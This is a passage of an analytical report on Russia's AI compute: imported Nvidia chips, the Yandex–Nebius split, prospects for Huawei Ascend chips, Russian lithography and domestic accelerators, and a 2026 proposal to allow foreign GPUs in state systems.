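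Access of this kind saves Russian companies a lot of compute, because American and Chinese models run on their developers' chips. Russian companies can also improve their own models by training them on thousands of worked examples generated by a stronger foreign model. American developers forbid customers to build competing models in this way, but they struggle to detect it when the requests come through many accounts.

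Access to foreign models through a reseller is too unreliable for a bank or a ministry to depend on. Either the foreign developer or the reseller can read what users send, or end the service without warning. Large Russian organisations can more safely run open-weight models on their own servers. Yandex Cloud's catalogue had more than 30 generative models in 2025, including some from foreign developers.

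### How Yandex's foreign business became Nebius

Until 2024 a Dutch company, Yandex N.V., owned Yandex, and its shares had traded in New York. The war made that structure unworkable because American investors could not trade the shares and the EU had sanctioned Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder, in June 2022.

In February 2024 Yandex N.V. agreed to sell its Russian business and some of its foreign ones to a group of Russian buyers for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. It completed the sale in July, according to BTW Media. The price reflected a discount of at least half, which the Russian government demanded from owners based in "unfriendly" countries. Yandex N.V. then renamed itself Nebius Group and became a cloud company for AI developers.

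The group kept about 1,300 employees, many of them engineers who had left Russia, and a data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland. By late 2023 that site had a supercomputer called ISEG, with H100s that the group could buy legally because they were going to Finland. The Top500 list of November 2023 gives ISEG 218,880 cores, which works out to exactly 190 servers with eight H100s and two 48-core processors each, or 1,520 H100s.

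The three supercomputers that stayed with the Russian company are equivalent to about 1,190 H100s. By this measure, the Dutch side left with more than half of the group's publicly known AI compute. Yandex lost a legal way to keep buying new H100s, along with many of the people who knew how to build large clusters. Russia did not lose any machines that were running there, because the Dutch side's H100s had never been in the country.

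Since then, the two companies have had very different access to money and hardware. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract to supply Microsoft with computing power worth $17.4 billion, more than three times what the buyers had paid for Yandex. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) argues that no company based in Russia could have won such a deal, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation would risk giving Russian state agencies access to its data. Sanctions alone would have prevented the deal, since a company in Russia could not have bought the chips.

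Nebius cannot legally share its new capacity with Yandex either. As an EU company, it has been subject to the ban on renting GPUs to Russian companies since 25 November 2025.

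## Can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's in Russia?

Chinese chips could do some of the work of running AI models in Russia, but they are unlikely to replace Nvidia's soon for training large models. Sber said in May 2026 that it hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, but no order seems to be public yet. Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, and its software is hard to work with. The chips are also scarce, but Sber would need few by Chinese standards, so its chances of getting them probably depend more on politics than on factory output.

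### Sber's search since May 2026

On 20 May, during Vladimir Putin's visit to China, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that Sber hoped it could use Chinese chips for GigaChat but did not name a chip, according to Bryanski of Reuters. Two weeks later, Bryanski and Fabrichnaya wrote in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* that during the trip Gref had discussed buying chips.

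In September Gref was still complaining about a lack of compute. He told Sber's GigaConf conference that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would last, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). He said success now depends on running many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power. His pessimism is weak evidence that he wasn't expecting thousands of new chips.

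Sber doesn't seem to have announced a purchase at AI Journey, its November conference, either. Gref said there that the AI bubble was deflating without endangering the economy, Vesti reported.

Sber may have bought Chinese chips quietly, because publicity might bring sanctions on the seller. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* reports that the bank already uses some Chinese alternatives alongside stockpiled Western GPUs, but gives no numbers. If that is right, Gref's talk of "hoping" suggests that the bank has few of them.

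Other Russian companies have tested alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Rubytech, which builds ready-made combinations of servers and software, ran Russian language models on Chinese GPUs, according to CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026). In November the IT group T1 reported testing more than 20 models on alternatives to Nvidia and said that the cost of inference could fall severalfold, according to CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026). Both companies sell IT systems and would profit from a new source of chips. Their tests are good evidence that Russian engineers can get sample chips, but much weaker evidence that anyone can get thousands of them.

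### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei is the most likely supplier because it makes most of China's AI chips. Its main product in 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Most of the Huawei figures below come from Epoch AI, and most of the Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Release |
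|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | none (about 0.8 at 16-bit) | none | 128 | 3.2 | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 96 or 144 | 4 | late 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | second half of 2026 |

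The 950PR suits the first stage of inference, called prefill, in which the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together and so does a lot of arithmetic for each parameter it fetches from memory. In the second stage, decode, the chip generates the answer, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. With the invented model, it has to read 20 gigabytes of active parameters for every token. A 950PR can do that 80 times a second, a 950DT 200 times and a B300 400 times. These are the most tokens per second that each chip can contribute for a single user.

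Huawei probably had to give the 950PR slow memory. Epoch AI infers from a picture of the chip that its memory is close to LPDDR, the type used in phones and laptops, which Chinese factories can make in large quantities. Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, the version for decode and training.

Epoch AI expects most of the 950DTs made in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes of memory rather than 144. Training the hypothetical model takes 3,200 gigabytes, which would require 34 of the 96-gigabyte chips or 23 of the 144-gigabyte ones.

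Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR much higher than Epoch AI does, placing its inference performance between the H100's and the H200's. The two ratings are compatible if the 950PR runs the model in 4-bit numbers, because it then reaches 2 petaflops, the same as the H100's 8-bit speed. But 4-bit arithmetic can make a model less accurate, and it doesn't increase the 950PR's bandwidth, which is half the H100's.

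Huawei is more competitive in networking. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of the older 910C chips so that every chip can send data to any other at full speed. One system has about as much computing power as 300 H100s, so two would be more powerful than Yandex's Chervonenkis. The chips in those two systems would cost only about $13 million. CloudMatrix is a more realistic purchase for a Russian company than Huawei's new SuperPoD, which connects 8,192 of the 950s.

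Unlike the smaller system, the SuperPoD has too many chips for Huawei to give them all equally fast connections, so Huawei grouped them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024. Data crossing between pods passes through shared links, which can become congested. Programmers therefore have to arrange the work so that chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

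### What a Russian order of 10,000 chips would mean

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects half of the 2026 chips to be 950PRs. The rest depend partly on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI calls this part of the estimate speculative.

Chinese buyers want all of them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion worth of 950PRs, according to Tom's Hardware. CNews, citing Reuters, reported in September that the price of a 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 (about $11,900). At those prices, ByteDance's order would be for 470,000 to 630,000 chips, or 63–84% of the year's planned output, though it would be fewer if the sum includes servers and networking. Alibaba and Tencent are also rushing to order the 950, but the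 size of their orders does not seem to be public. If ByteDance gets everything it ordered, 120,000 to 280,000 950PRs would be left for all other customers.

The next table shows an order of 10,000 chips at the September prices, which cover only the cards.

| | 950PR | 950DT | 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated output in 2026 | 750,000 | 320,000 | 430,000 |
| Share taken by 10,000 chips | 1.3% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
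| Price of 10,000 cards | $119 million | $373 million | $164 million |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 5,050 | 5,050 | 7,900 |

Huawei makes 10,000 of its 950PR chips in about five days. That many would increase Russia's AI compute by around half if the country had about 10,000 H100-equivalents before the drone strikes. Losing them would barely affect ByteDance. The queue for Huawei's chips is an obstacle for an ordinary foreign customer, but Huawei could supply Sber if Beijing wanted it to.

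According to Tom's Hardware, it takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into finished processors. Even if Huawei had started new wafers for Sber on the day Gref spoke, the chips would not be ready until January 2027.

By then the 950 will be close to replacement. Huawei has moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027 and says the 960 is about twice as fast, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). The earlier launch doesn't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory, so the total number of chips may not rise much. Russia could still benefit if Chinese companies move to the 960 and give up older chips.

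Russian companies have a reason to consider the Chinese cards despite their low speed, which is price. Per H100-equivalent, the 910C costs about $21,000, the 950PR $24,000 and the 950DT $74,000. The server that Selectel's chief executive priced at $1 million in Russia works out to about $55,000 per H100-equivalent if it holds eight B300s, or $125,000 if it holds eight H100s. Those figures include the rest of the server, and an importer would add to the Chinese prices, but the 910C and 950PR would probably still be cheaper. T1's claim about cheaper inference is therefore believable at Russian prices, as long as the software works well.

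The 950DT is a worse deal. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumed, the chip offers as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. At the September price of more than $37,000, it offers about half as much. For Russian buyers who pay double for a B300, the two chips would offer roughly equal bandwidth per dollar at the September price, but the B300 would offer about twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar.

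### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software platform is CANN. Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya that CUDA had become the industry standard and that any other chip would struggle to set a new one.

Huawei supplies an add-on for PyTorch, so programs that use only standard functions are easy to move to its Ascend chips. Custom routines are harder to move because they have to be rewritten. On a GPU, a programmer writes instructions for a single element of a table, and the hardware runs thousands of copies of them at once. Earlier Ascend chips, including the 910C, apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers, so the programmer has to arrange the data into suitable rows first. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 adds hardware for the GPU style of programming. This should make code written for Nvidia chips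 easier to adapt, but old CUDA programs will still need changes.

Next, the developer has to check the results. Two chips can round numbers differently, and over millions of training steps a small difference can make a model worse or cause the run to collapse. Engineers usually feed both chips the same data, compare the output of each layer and then compare a short training run on each. They then tune how the chips exchange data, using another Huawei library in place of Nvidia's.

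The program that serves a model can matter more than the chip. Epoch AI cites measurements of one Nvidia system that produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Nvidia users can pick the faster one because many people have tested and improved both. Huawei has published the code for many components of its CANN software to attract outside help, but Epoch AI considers CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

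Sber and Yandex would also have to keep using CUDA for the Nvidia chips they own. Training one model on both Nvidia and Ascend chips is technically possible but slow and awkward, so in practice the Ascends would form a separate cluster with its own engineers. There seems to be no published estimate of what this would cost either company.

Sberbank could sensibly use its first Chinese chips to run GigaChat for customers, which would free Nvidia chips for training. Running a model, known as inference, needs far less custom code than training one, works on small groups of chips and suits the 950PR, the version Huawei makes in the largest numbers. Sberbank could also easily switch back if the chips performed poorly. Gref's statement is consistent with this plan, since he spoke of using the chips for GigaChat and did not mention training.

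### Training large models on Ascend

The best-known attempt by a company other than Huawei to train an AI model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. DeepSeek, one of China's strongest AI developers, could not complete a training run for its R2 model, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI reports. DeepSeek is known for getting unusually good performance out of its hardware, so its failure is a bad sign for less experienced customers.

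Huawei itself has had more success with its chips. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, all of them active, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, which takes about 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule. It also reported training a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 chips at 30% utilisation. Huawei wants to sell the chips and employs the people who designed them, so customers will probably get worse results, at least at first.

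Companies other than Huawei are now catching up in training large models on its chips. In November 2026 the state-owned operator China Telecom presented Xing4.1-P, a model with 285 billion parameters trained on 8,192 Huawei chips (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Китай обучил ИИ-модель на 285 млрд параметров с помощью 8192 собственных ускорителей*). State companies are under pressure to show that Chinese hardware works, but completing a model this large suggests that a large Ascend cluster can now stay stable through a long training run. DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again, training its V5 model on the Ascend 950 (Jin, 2026, *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend*).

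If DeepSeek's V5 succeeds, it will give Russian buyers better evidence than anything Huawei has published. DeepSeek also tends to publish its code and methods, which Sber could copy.

At 30% utilisation, 10,000 of the 950DTs would complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 77 days, assuming that their 16-bit speed is half their 8-bit speed. At 40%, which a good Nvidia cluster reaches, they would take about 58 days. A Russian company could tolerate the extra 19 days, but repeated crashes like those in DeepSeek's run would be a much bigger problem, especially without help from Huawei's engineers.

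### China's reasons to sell and to hold back

China already supplies most of Russia's imported electronics, and the declaration that Putin and Xi Jinping signed in May called for closer cooperation on AI. Besides money, Huawei would gain more developers to find faults in CANN and write software for it, since Russia has many good programmers with few alternatives.

Selling Ascend chips to Russia would also give Beijing influence. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Moscow's drive for technological independence has only shifted its dependence from the United States towards China. Russian companies already rely on Chinese open-weight models. If they used Ascend chips, they would also need Huawei for drivers, repairs and new versions of CANN. They could not count on help from a worldwide community of users, as they do with CUDA.

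China's main reason to hold back chips from Russia is that it is short of them itself. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Beijing has encouraged this by keeping Nvidia's H200s out of the mainland. Because it has told its own companies to do without H200s, it would find it hard to justify sending Huawei's best chips to a Russian bank.

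The United States also claims authority over Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that Huawei had probably developed or made the 910B, 910C and 910D in violation of US export law, so anyone using them without a licence could face penalties. BIS first said this applied to use "anywhere in the world", but soon removed the phrase. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the measure might be breaking Chinese law.

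The American claim is strongest for the 910C. Epoch AI notes that a teardown of the chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had obtained the TSMC wafers through a front company. The 950 is newer than the warning and contains more Chinese parts, but SMIC, which manufactures it, also uses American machines, so BIS could apply the same reasoning.

Sber can mostly ignore this threat because it has been under US blocking sanctions since 2022. Huawei has more to lose. It has been on the BIS Entity List since 2019, so further export restrictions would change little, but the US Treasury has not frozen its assets or cut it off from dollar payments. A large open sale to Sber would give the Treasury a reason to do so, and could endanger Huawei's sales of phones and telecoms equipment in dozens of countries. Huawei has been careful in Russia before. In 2022 the Russian press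 reported that it had stopped taking new orders there and was closing its division for business customers.

Payment may be the hardest part, because 10,000 of the cheapest chips in the table cost more than $100 million, and a large Chinese bank is unlikely to risk secondary sanctions by handling such a sum from Sber. Sber could pay through a small regional bank with no American business, or split the order among traders, as Russian importers of Nvidia servers have done. Splitting the order would work for a few hundred chips, but if Sber bought thousands, Huawei would almost certainly notice where they were going, because the buyer would soon need Huawei's help to make them work.

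### Other Chinese chips in Russia

Huawei's Chinese competitors, including Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, seem to have no documented large sales of AI accelerators in Russia. They face the same memory shortage as Huawei, and CNews reported that all three had raised their prices by September. Their software has fewer users than CANN, so porting a model to their chips would probably be at least as hard.

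Gaming cards are easier to buy. Lisuan, a Shanghai start-up, sells a card of its own design for about $480, according to Tom's Hardware. The card would be little use for training a large model.

Some Chinese chips may arrive under Russian names. Tramplin Electronics, a Siberian company less than a year old, announced 16- and 32-core processors called Irtysh. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua found that their specifications and packaging matched chips from the Chinese maker Loongson. These are CPUs, which can control a server's accelerators but not replace them. Somebody also relabelled the Nvidia parts in Moscow State University's supercomputer. If importers relabel Chinese accelerators too, outsiders will find it hard to count them.

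Government rules are becoming more favourable to Chinese chips. State bodies and operators of critical infrastructure are supposed to move to "trusted" systems built from approved components. In October a government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in these systems because there are no Russian ones, CNews reported. The change would help Chinese suppliers most, since they, unlike Nvidia, can at least sign contracts with Russian state customers.

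Ready-made systems with Chinese GPUs could go on sale in Russia in 2027, according to Ведомости's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026). In August, before drones hit the data centres of Yandex and Sber, the companies the newspaper consulted did not expect these systems to replace Nvidia's chips on a large scale yet. By mid-November Antipov was describing a "real microchip famine" among Russian companies, which may make them more willing to accept Chinese chips.

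## Can Russia make its own AI chips?

Russian engineers can design AI chips, but no Russian factory can make one that would be very useful for training a large model. The most advanced manufacturing process in the country is probably 90 nanometres (nm), which Nvidia was using in 2006, and Russian-built chipmaking machines are even further behind. The Russian-designed accelerators on sale are suited to cameras and similar devices. Even these were almost certainly made in foreign factories, so sanctions can stop their production too.

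### Designed in Moscow, made in Taiwan

Like Nvidia and most other chip designers, Russia's two main processor designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, have no factories of their own. Their Elbrus and Baikal chips are general-purpose processors for computers and servers, not AI accelerators. TSMC made almost all of these processors, mostly on a 28 nm process, according to *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023). The number in a process's name once gave the size of the chip's smallest features. A smaller number still means that more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, fit in the same area.

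MCST and Baikal had their processors made in Taiwan because they had no good alternative at home. The Soviet Union's chip industry was already behind the West's, and when the country broke up, important factories and design centres ended up in Ukraine and Belarus. MCST did have one processor, the Elbrus-2SM, made in Russia, at the Mikron factory near Moscow on a 90 nm process. It had two cores running at 300 megahertz, while the Elbrus-8C, which TSMC made on a 28 nm process, has eight cores running at 1,300 megahertz.

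TSMC stopped deliveries almost immediately after the invasion, and American and Taiwanese export rules then made it illegal to resume them. Baikal's 16 nm server processor, the Baikal-S, never reached mass production. British sanctions on Baikal also cut it off from new designs by Arm, the British company whose architecture Baikal uses. Baikal's old licences remained valid, but Urusov thought it very unlikely that any factory would make its next generation of chips without new licences. MCST doesn't need Arm licences for its Elbrus chips because it owns the Elbrus architecture.

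Moving a chip design to another factory is slow, even if that factory is willing to make it. Every manufacturer has its own rules for how thin a wire can be or how close together two transistors can sit, so adapting a design made for TSMC is only slightly easier than starting again. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make 28 nm chips for Russia. But SMIC still relies on American machines, and in March 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to essentially shut it down if it supplied Russia.

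Some Russian planners expect to use Chinese factories. In March 2025 the industry ministry told MCST to provide specifications for Elbrus-Next, a new processor for a Russian games console. www1.ru's *Russian PlayStation analogue to receive new Elbrus-Next gaming processor* (2025) put the cost at 20 billion roubles and reported that production would probably be in China. The ministry had not yet agreed the funding, and no finished chip seems to have appeared since.

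Urusov predicted in 2023 that the computing power available to Russian companies would keep falling and that Russian manufacturers would not make up the shortfall. The first prediction was wrong for AI, since thousands of H100s arrived from India the next year. The second has been much more accurate.

### What Russian factories can make

Mikron, in Zelenograd on the edge of Moscow, is the most advanced Russian chipmaker with regular production. It makes chips at 180 nm and, in smaller numbers, at 90 nm. It announced a 65 nm process more than ten years ago, but there is no sign of large-scale production. NM-Tech, also in Zelenograd, took over a factory planned for 130 to 90 nm, whose previous owner, Angstrem-T, went bankrupt before production got going. The older Angstrem plant uses much coarser processes. None of them seems to publish current output by process, so it is unclear how many 90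 nm chips Russia makes.

These factories mostly make microcontrollers, chips for bank cards and passports, and specialised processors for industry and the armed forces. These products don't need a modern manufacturing process, but the factories do need foreign equipment, spare parts and materials, so even this production is vulnerable to sanctions. Urusov notes that American restrictions on Angstrem in 2016 made its machines much harder to service. CNews reported that in October 2026 the EU sanctioned about 200 Russian IT and electronics companies, among them subsidiaries of Element, the group that includes Mikron.

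The government plans to combine the factories of NM-Tech, Element and Angstrem in a state-controlled holding, the United Microelectronics Company, which would receive a trillion roubles by 2030, according to Wigner's *Tudományos-technológiai sajtószemle*, a Hungarian digest of technology news. The holding would aim to develop processes of 28 nm and below. The state budget would provide 750 billion roubles and Sber 250 billion. At 90 roubles to the dollar, the total is about $11 billion over several years, while TSMC spent around $40 billion on factories and equipment in 2025.

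### Russian lithography machines

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a glass plate carrying part of the circuit's pattern, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory then etches or deposits material where the light fell and repeats the process dozens of times with different masks. The machine limits how small the circuit's features can be. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market and is not allowed to sell to Russia.

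The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre (ZNTC) has developed a 350 nm machine with Planar, a Belarusian company that has kept its Soviet-era engineering tradition. A consultant quoted in *Чипы без ASML* (Dexter, 2026) says Planar has most of the expertise and Russia mainly provides the orders and the money.

| Equipment | Earlier target | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm lithography machine | 2024 | Development finished in 2025; first production model due at a customer in December 2026 |
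| 130 nm lithography machine | 2026 | Prototype built; acceptance tests due to end by the new year |
| 90 nm lithography machine | none found | Specification ready; contractor not yet chosen in September |
| Tools for making 90–65 nm photomasks | 2026–27 | In development |
| Chip production at 28 nm | 2030 in a 2022 plan, 2027 in a 2023 one | No Russian lithography machine in sight |

The 350 nm machine exists, though it is about a year late. Its first buyer is Mapper, a Moscow factory that makes tiny mechanical parts in silicon and handles up to 5,000 wafers a year. Dexter, citing CNews, reports that the machine costs 392 million roubles before tax and can process 43 wafers of 200 millimetres an hour. Foreign equivalents cost 40–60% more. The Russian machine would suit power electronics and car parts, but the world's leading chipmakers were using 350 nm in the mid-1990s.

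The industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said on 28 September that acceptance tests of the 130 nm machine would start that autumn and finish by the end of the year, according to РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026). If they do, Russia will have met its 2026 target for a working machine. Selling it in 2027, as planned, looks harder. A 350 nm machine takes about 18 months to build after the customer pays a deposit. If the 130 nm model takes as long, ZNTC would have had to start building a production machine by June 2026, before the tests were due to start, to deliver it by the end of 2027.

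Neither machine would let Russia make more advanced chips than it can now. Mikron already works at 90 nm with imported equipment, so the Russian machines would only make its factories easier to maintain and expand. Replacing the imported equipment at 90 nm depends on a machine that had no contractor in September.

Other parts of the programme are further along. In July CNews reported that ZNTC had developed an electron-beam machine for 150 nm patterns. It draws patterns directly, so it can make photomasks or print a few chips without a mask, but it is far too slow for mass production. First deputy prime minister Denis Manturov said a photomask centre in Zelenograd was almost finished and would move in stages to 28 nm (Dexter, 2026, *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*). A 28 nm mask is of little use for production without a machine that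 can print from it. The wider equipment programme has over 240 billion roubles in funding and is supposed to replace about 70% of imported chipmaking equipment and materials by 2030.

### Why an old process cannot compete

Nvidia's past chips show roughly what a well-designed chip can do on each process. The GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006, a gaming card and the first to support CUDA, used TSMC's 90 nm process. The table compares it with a 28 nm card and the H100. The figures are approximate, and all speeds are for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the only floating-point format that all three were built for.

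| | GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | GTX Titan X (2015) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 90 nm | 28 nm | 4 nm class |
| Transistors per mm² | 1.4 million | 13 million | 98 million |
| 32-bit speed (teraflops) | 0.35 | 6.6 | 67 |
| Power (watts) | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| Speed per watt (gigaflops) | 2.3 | 26 | 96 |
| Memory (GB) | 0.75 | 12 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 86 | 336 | 3,350 |

The H100 has 80 billion transistors. At the density of a 90 nm process, they would cover about 57,000 square millimetres, or almost two 200-millimetre wafers. No factory could make a chip that large, so a Russian designer would have to spread the work over many smaller ones.

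Matching one H100 would take about 190 chips like the one in the 8800 GTX, using 29 kilowatts instead of 0.7. The H100 has units for multiplying matrices that make it about 15 times faster at 16-bit AI work than the table shows. The estimate assumes that the Russian chip also has such units and gets the same speedup from them. A cluster equal to 1,000 H100s would need about 190,000 chips and 29 megawatts, more than half the 2024 grid connection of Yandex's Kaluga data centre. All 190,000 chips would also have to exchange results at every training step.

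A better lithography machine alone would not give Russia the memory that AI chips need. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips joined to the processor by thousands of very fine connections. South Korean and American companies make most of these stacks, and Russia does not produce even ordinary computer memory on a large scale.

The prospects are much better at 28 nm, at least for inference. Google's first AI chip, deployed in its data centres in 2015, used a 28 nm process and did 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on at most 75 watts. It had about a twentieth of an H100's 8-bit speed but did nearly half as much work per watt. Its memory bandwidth was only about a hundredth of the H100's, which would make it very slow at generating text with a large language model. If Russia could produce 28 nm chips by 2030, it could in principle build a similar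 chip.

### The domestic accelerators

The best-documented Russian accelerators are the NeuroMatrix chips from NTC Module (Modul in Russian), a research centre founded in 1990 that also makes avionics and video-recognition systems. It reportedly also owned one of the country's strongest clusters of Nvidia servers. According to NTC Module, one of its cards for ordinary computers reaches 512 gigaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, uses up to 25 watts and has up to 5 gigabytes of memory. The card's processor is a 28 nm chip, so it cannot have been made in a Russian factory, and TSMC is the most likely manufacturer.

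The card's specifications mention only 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it would gain nothing from the 16-bit format used in most AI training. It would take about 1,900 cards to match one H100's 16-bit speed, and about 970,000 to match Chervonenkis. Each card's memory could hold a language model with just over a billion parameters at 32 bits each.

However, the card is fast enough to be useful for recognising images. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, has 25 million parameters and needs about 8 billion operations per picture. At 40% utilisation, the card could process about 25 pictures a second, enough to check every frame of one ordinary video stream.

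Module also sells a larger accelerator, the NMQuad. In November 2026 the server maker E-Flops confirmed that the NMQuad worked in two of its servers, according to CNews' *«Е-Флопс» и НТЦ «Модуль» подтвердили совместимость модульных серверов М1 и М2* (2026). Module is therefore still marketing the NMQuad, but a compatibility test doesn't show whether a factory still makes the chips or Module is selling its remaining stock.

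Hi-Tech, a company in the Technopolis Moscow special economic zone, has a newer accelerator called LinQ HX. Module's chips are much older, so LinQ HX can't be the country's first neural-network accelerator in any ordinary sense, although CNews described it that way in July 2026. The trade journal electronics.ru has carried a description of Module as practically the only Russian company offering its own AI hardware. Hi-Tech's claim to be first may rest on its own processor architecture. The industry ministry entered the chip in its register of Russian products in 2025, according to the zone's own publication, *The uniqueness of the neural network accelerator* (2026).

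Hi-Tech is now looking for users. CNews reported in October that the company had agreed to work with a technical university in Novosibirsk on computer vision and robotics. The newspaper Московская правда described the chip as intended for robots and smart-city systems. In December, Hi-Tech signed an agreement with K2 NeuroTech, a company that builds AI systems for businesses, according to CNews' *«ХайТэк» и «К2 НейроТех» договорились разрабатывать и внедрять решения для ИИ* (2026). The agreement also covers high-performance computing, but it is a plan to develop products together, not an order for a stated number of chips.

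Motiv NT developed its Altai chips with support from the security company Kaspersky. Their artificial neurons send a pulse only when their input is strong enough, so the chips use very little power when a sensor detects no change. Motiv NT announced the third generation in May 2025 and promised samples in 2026, according to www1.ru's *Russian "Altai-3" processor replicates neuron operation and outperforms Nvidia analogs in efficiency* (2025). The company does not seem to have delivered any. The efficiency claim in the headline would at best apply to networks designed for this kind of chip, which excludes today's large language models.

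| Chip | Speed | Process and place of manufacture | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroMatrix card | 0.5 teraflops (32-bit) | 28 nm, abroad, probably TSMC | Video, signal processing | Product |
| NMQuad | about 2 teraflops (32-bit), if it has four of the same processors | 28 nm, abroad, probably TSMC | Servers for small AI models | Product |
| LinQ HX | no independent test found | not confirmed | Computer vision, robots, city systems | Registered product |
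| Robodeus | no independent test found | not confirmed | AI devices | electronics.ru quotes an expert who lists it as an existing platform; no known sales |
| Altai-3 | not public | not confirmed (Altai-1 was 28 nm) | Low-power sensors | Announcement only |

No reliable delivery figures seem to exist for any of these chips. The numbers are likely to be small, because the makers would probably advertise a sale of thousands unless the buyer was military.

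### The October proposal to admit foreign GPUs

The government working group proposed on 12 October 2026 that foreign GPUs be allowed in state systems and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, CNews reported, citing Forbes. Under the three conditions Jin lists, the industry ministry would have to confirm that the official registers contain no Russian equipment with the required performance, the buyer would have to declare the foreign chips, and the FSB, Russia's security service, would have to approve the security measures.

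The proposal is an unusually clear official admission that Russian accelerators are not good enough. It is believable because it goes against years of policy favouring domestic products. Jin explains that specialised applications may need only tens or hundreds of accelerators, while training and running models with hundreds of billions of parameters can take thousands. The business site RB.RU described the exception as temporary, but it could last for decades if it stays in place until Russian chips are comparable with foreign ones.

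The register condition could cause trouble because LinQ HX is already in the industry ministry's register, and an official who wanted to protect Russian suppliers could treat LinQ HX as an equivalent for some jobs. A buyer could avoid this by specifying, for example, 80 gigabytes of fast memory per chip. The working group also warned that foreign hardware may not work properly with Russian software.

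The digital ministry replied only that other agencies would have to agree and that cybersecurity rules still applied. The exception does not seem to have taken effect by early December. It would let more Russian customers legally buy Nvidia servers but would not make the servers easier to find.

### What a "Russian AI server" is

Yadro, Delta Computers, Fplus, RDW Computers and other Russian companies sell AI servers under their own names. They usually design or assemble the servers in Russia, often including the circuit board and some of the control software, but the accelerators are foreign.

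In February, RDW Computers (2026) announced a typical example, the Khibiny G312. The server has Intel Xeon processors, room for four graphics accelerators and NVLink, Nvidia's technology for connecting its own GPUs, so nobody could build it from Russian chips. RDW argued that a server with four accelerators is enough for most organisations and more economical than one with eight.

Russian makers add little of the value of a large AI server. Shreya's servers, for example, cost no more than the release price of their eight H100s. A Russian maker can save some money on the case, board and assembly, but it still has to import the most expensive parts. An official count of Russian-made AI servers would therefore overstate the country's independence, and adding it to a count of imported GPUs would count the same chips twice.

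Local assembly still has practical advantages. The maker can repair the servers without Dell's help, check their remote-management software, and adapt them to whichever accelerators an importer can find. It can also switch from Nvidia to Chinese cards more easily than a customer with finished Dell servers can.

The state has been trying to increase the domestic content of Russian electronics. In August the industry ministry limited electronics subsidies to a list of critical products, including circuit boards, single-board computers and ready-made blocks of chip design. CNews called this an attempt to close loopholes for foreign components. The change may lead to more Russian-made boards, but the part Russia lacks is the accelerator. The EU's October sanctions also covered Aquarius, one of the largest Russian computer makers, which could make it harder for the company to buy some of its other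 imported components.

### Is the programme worth it?

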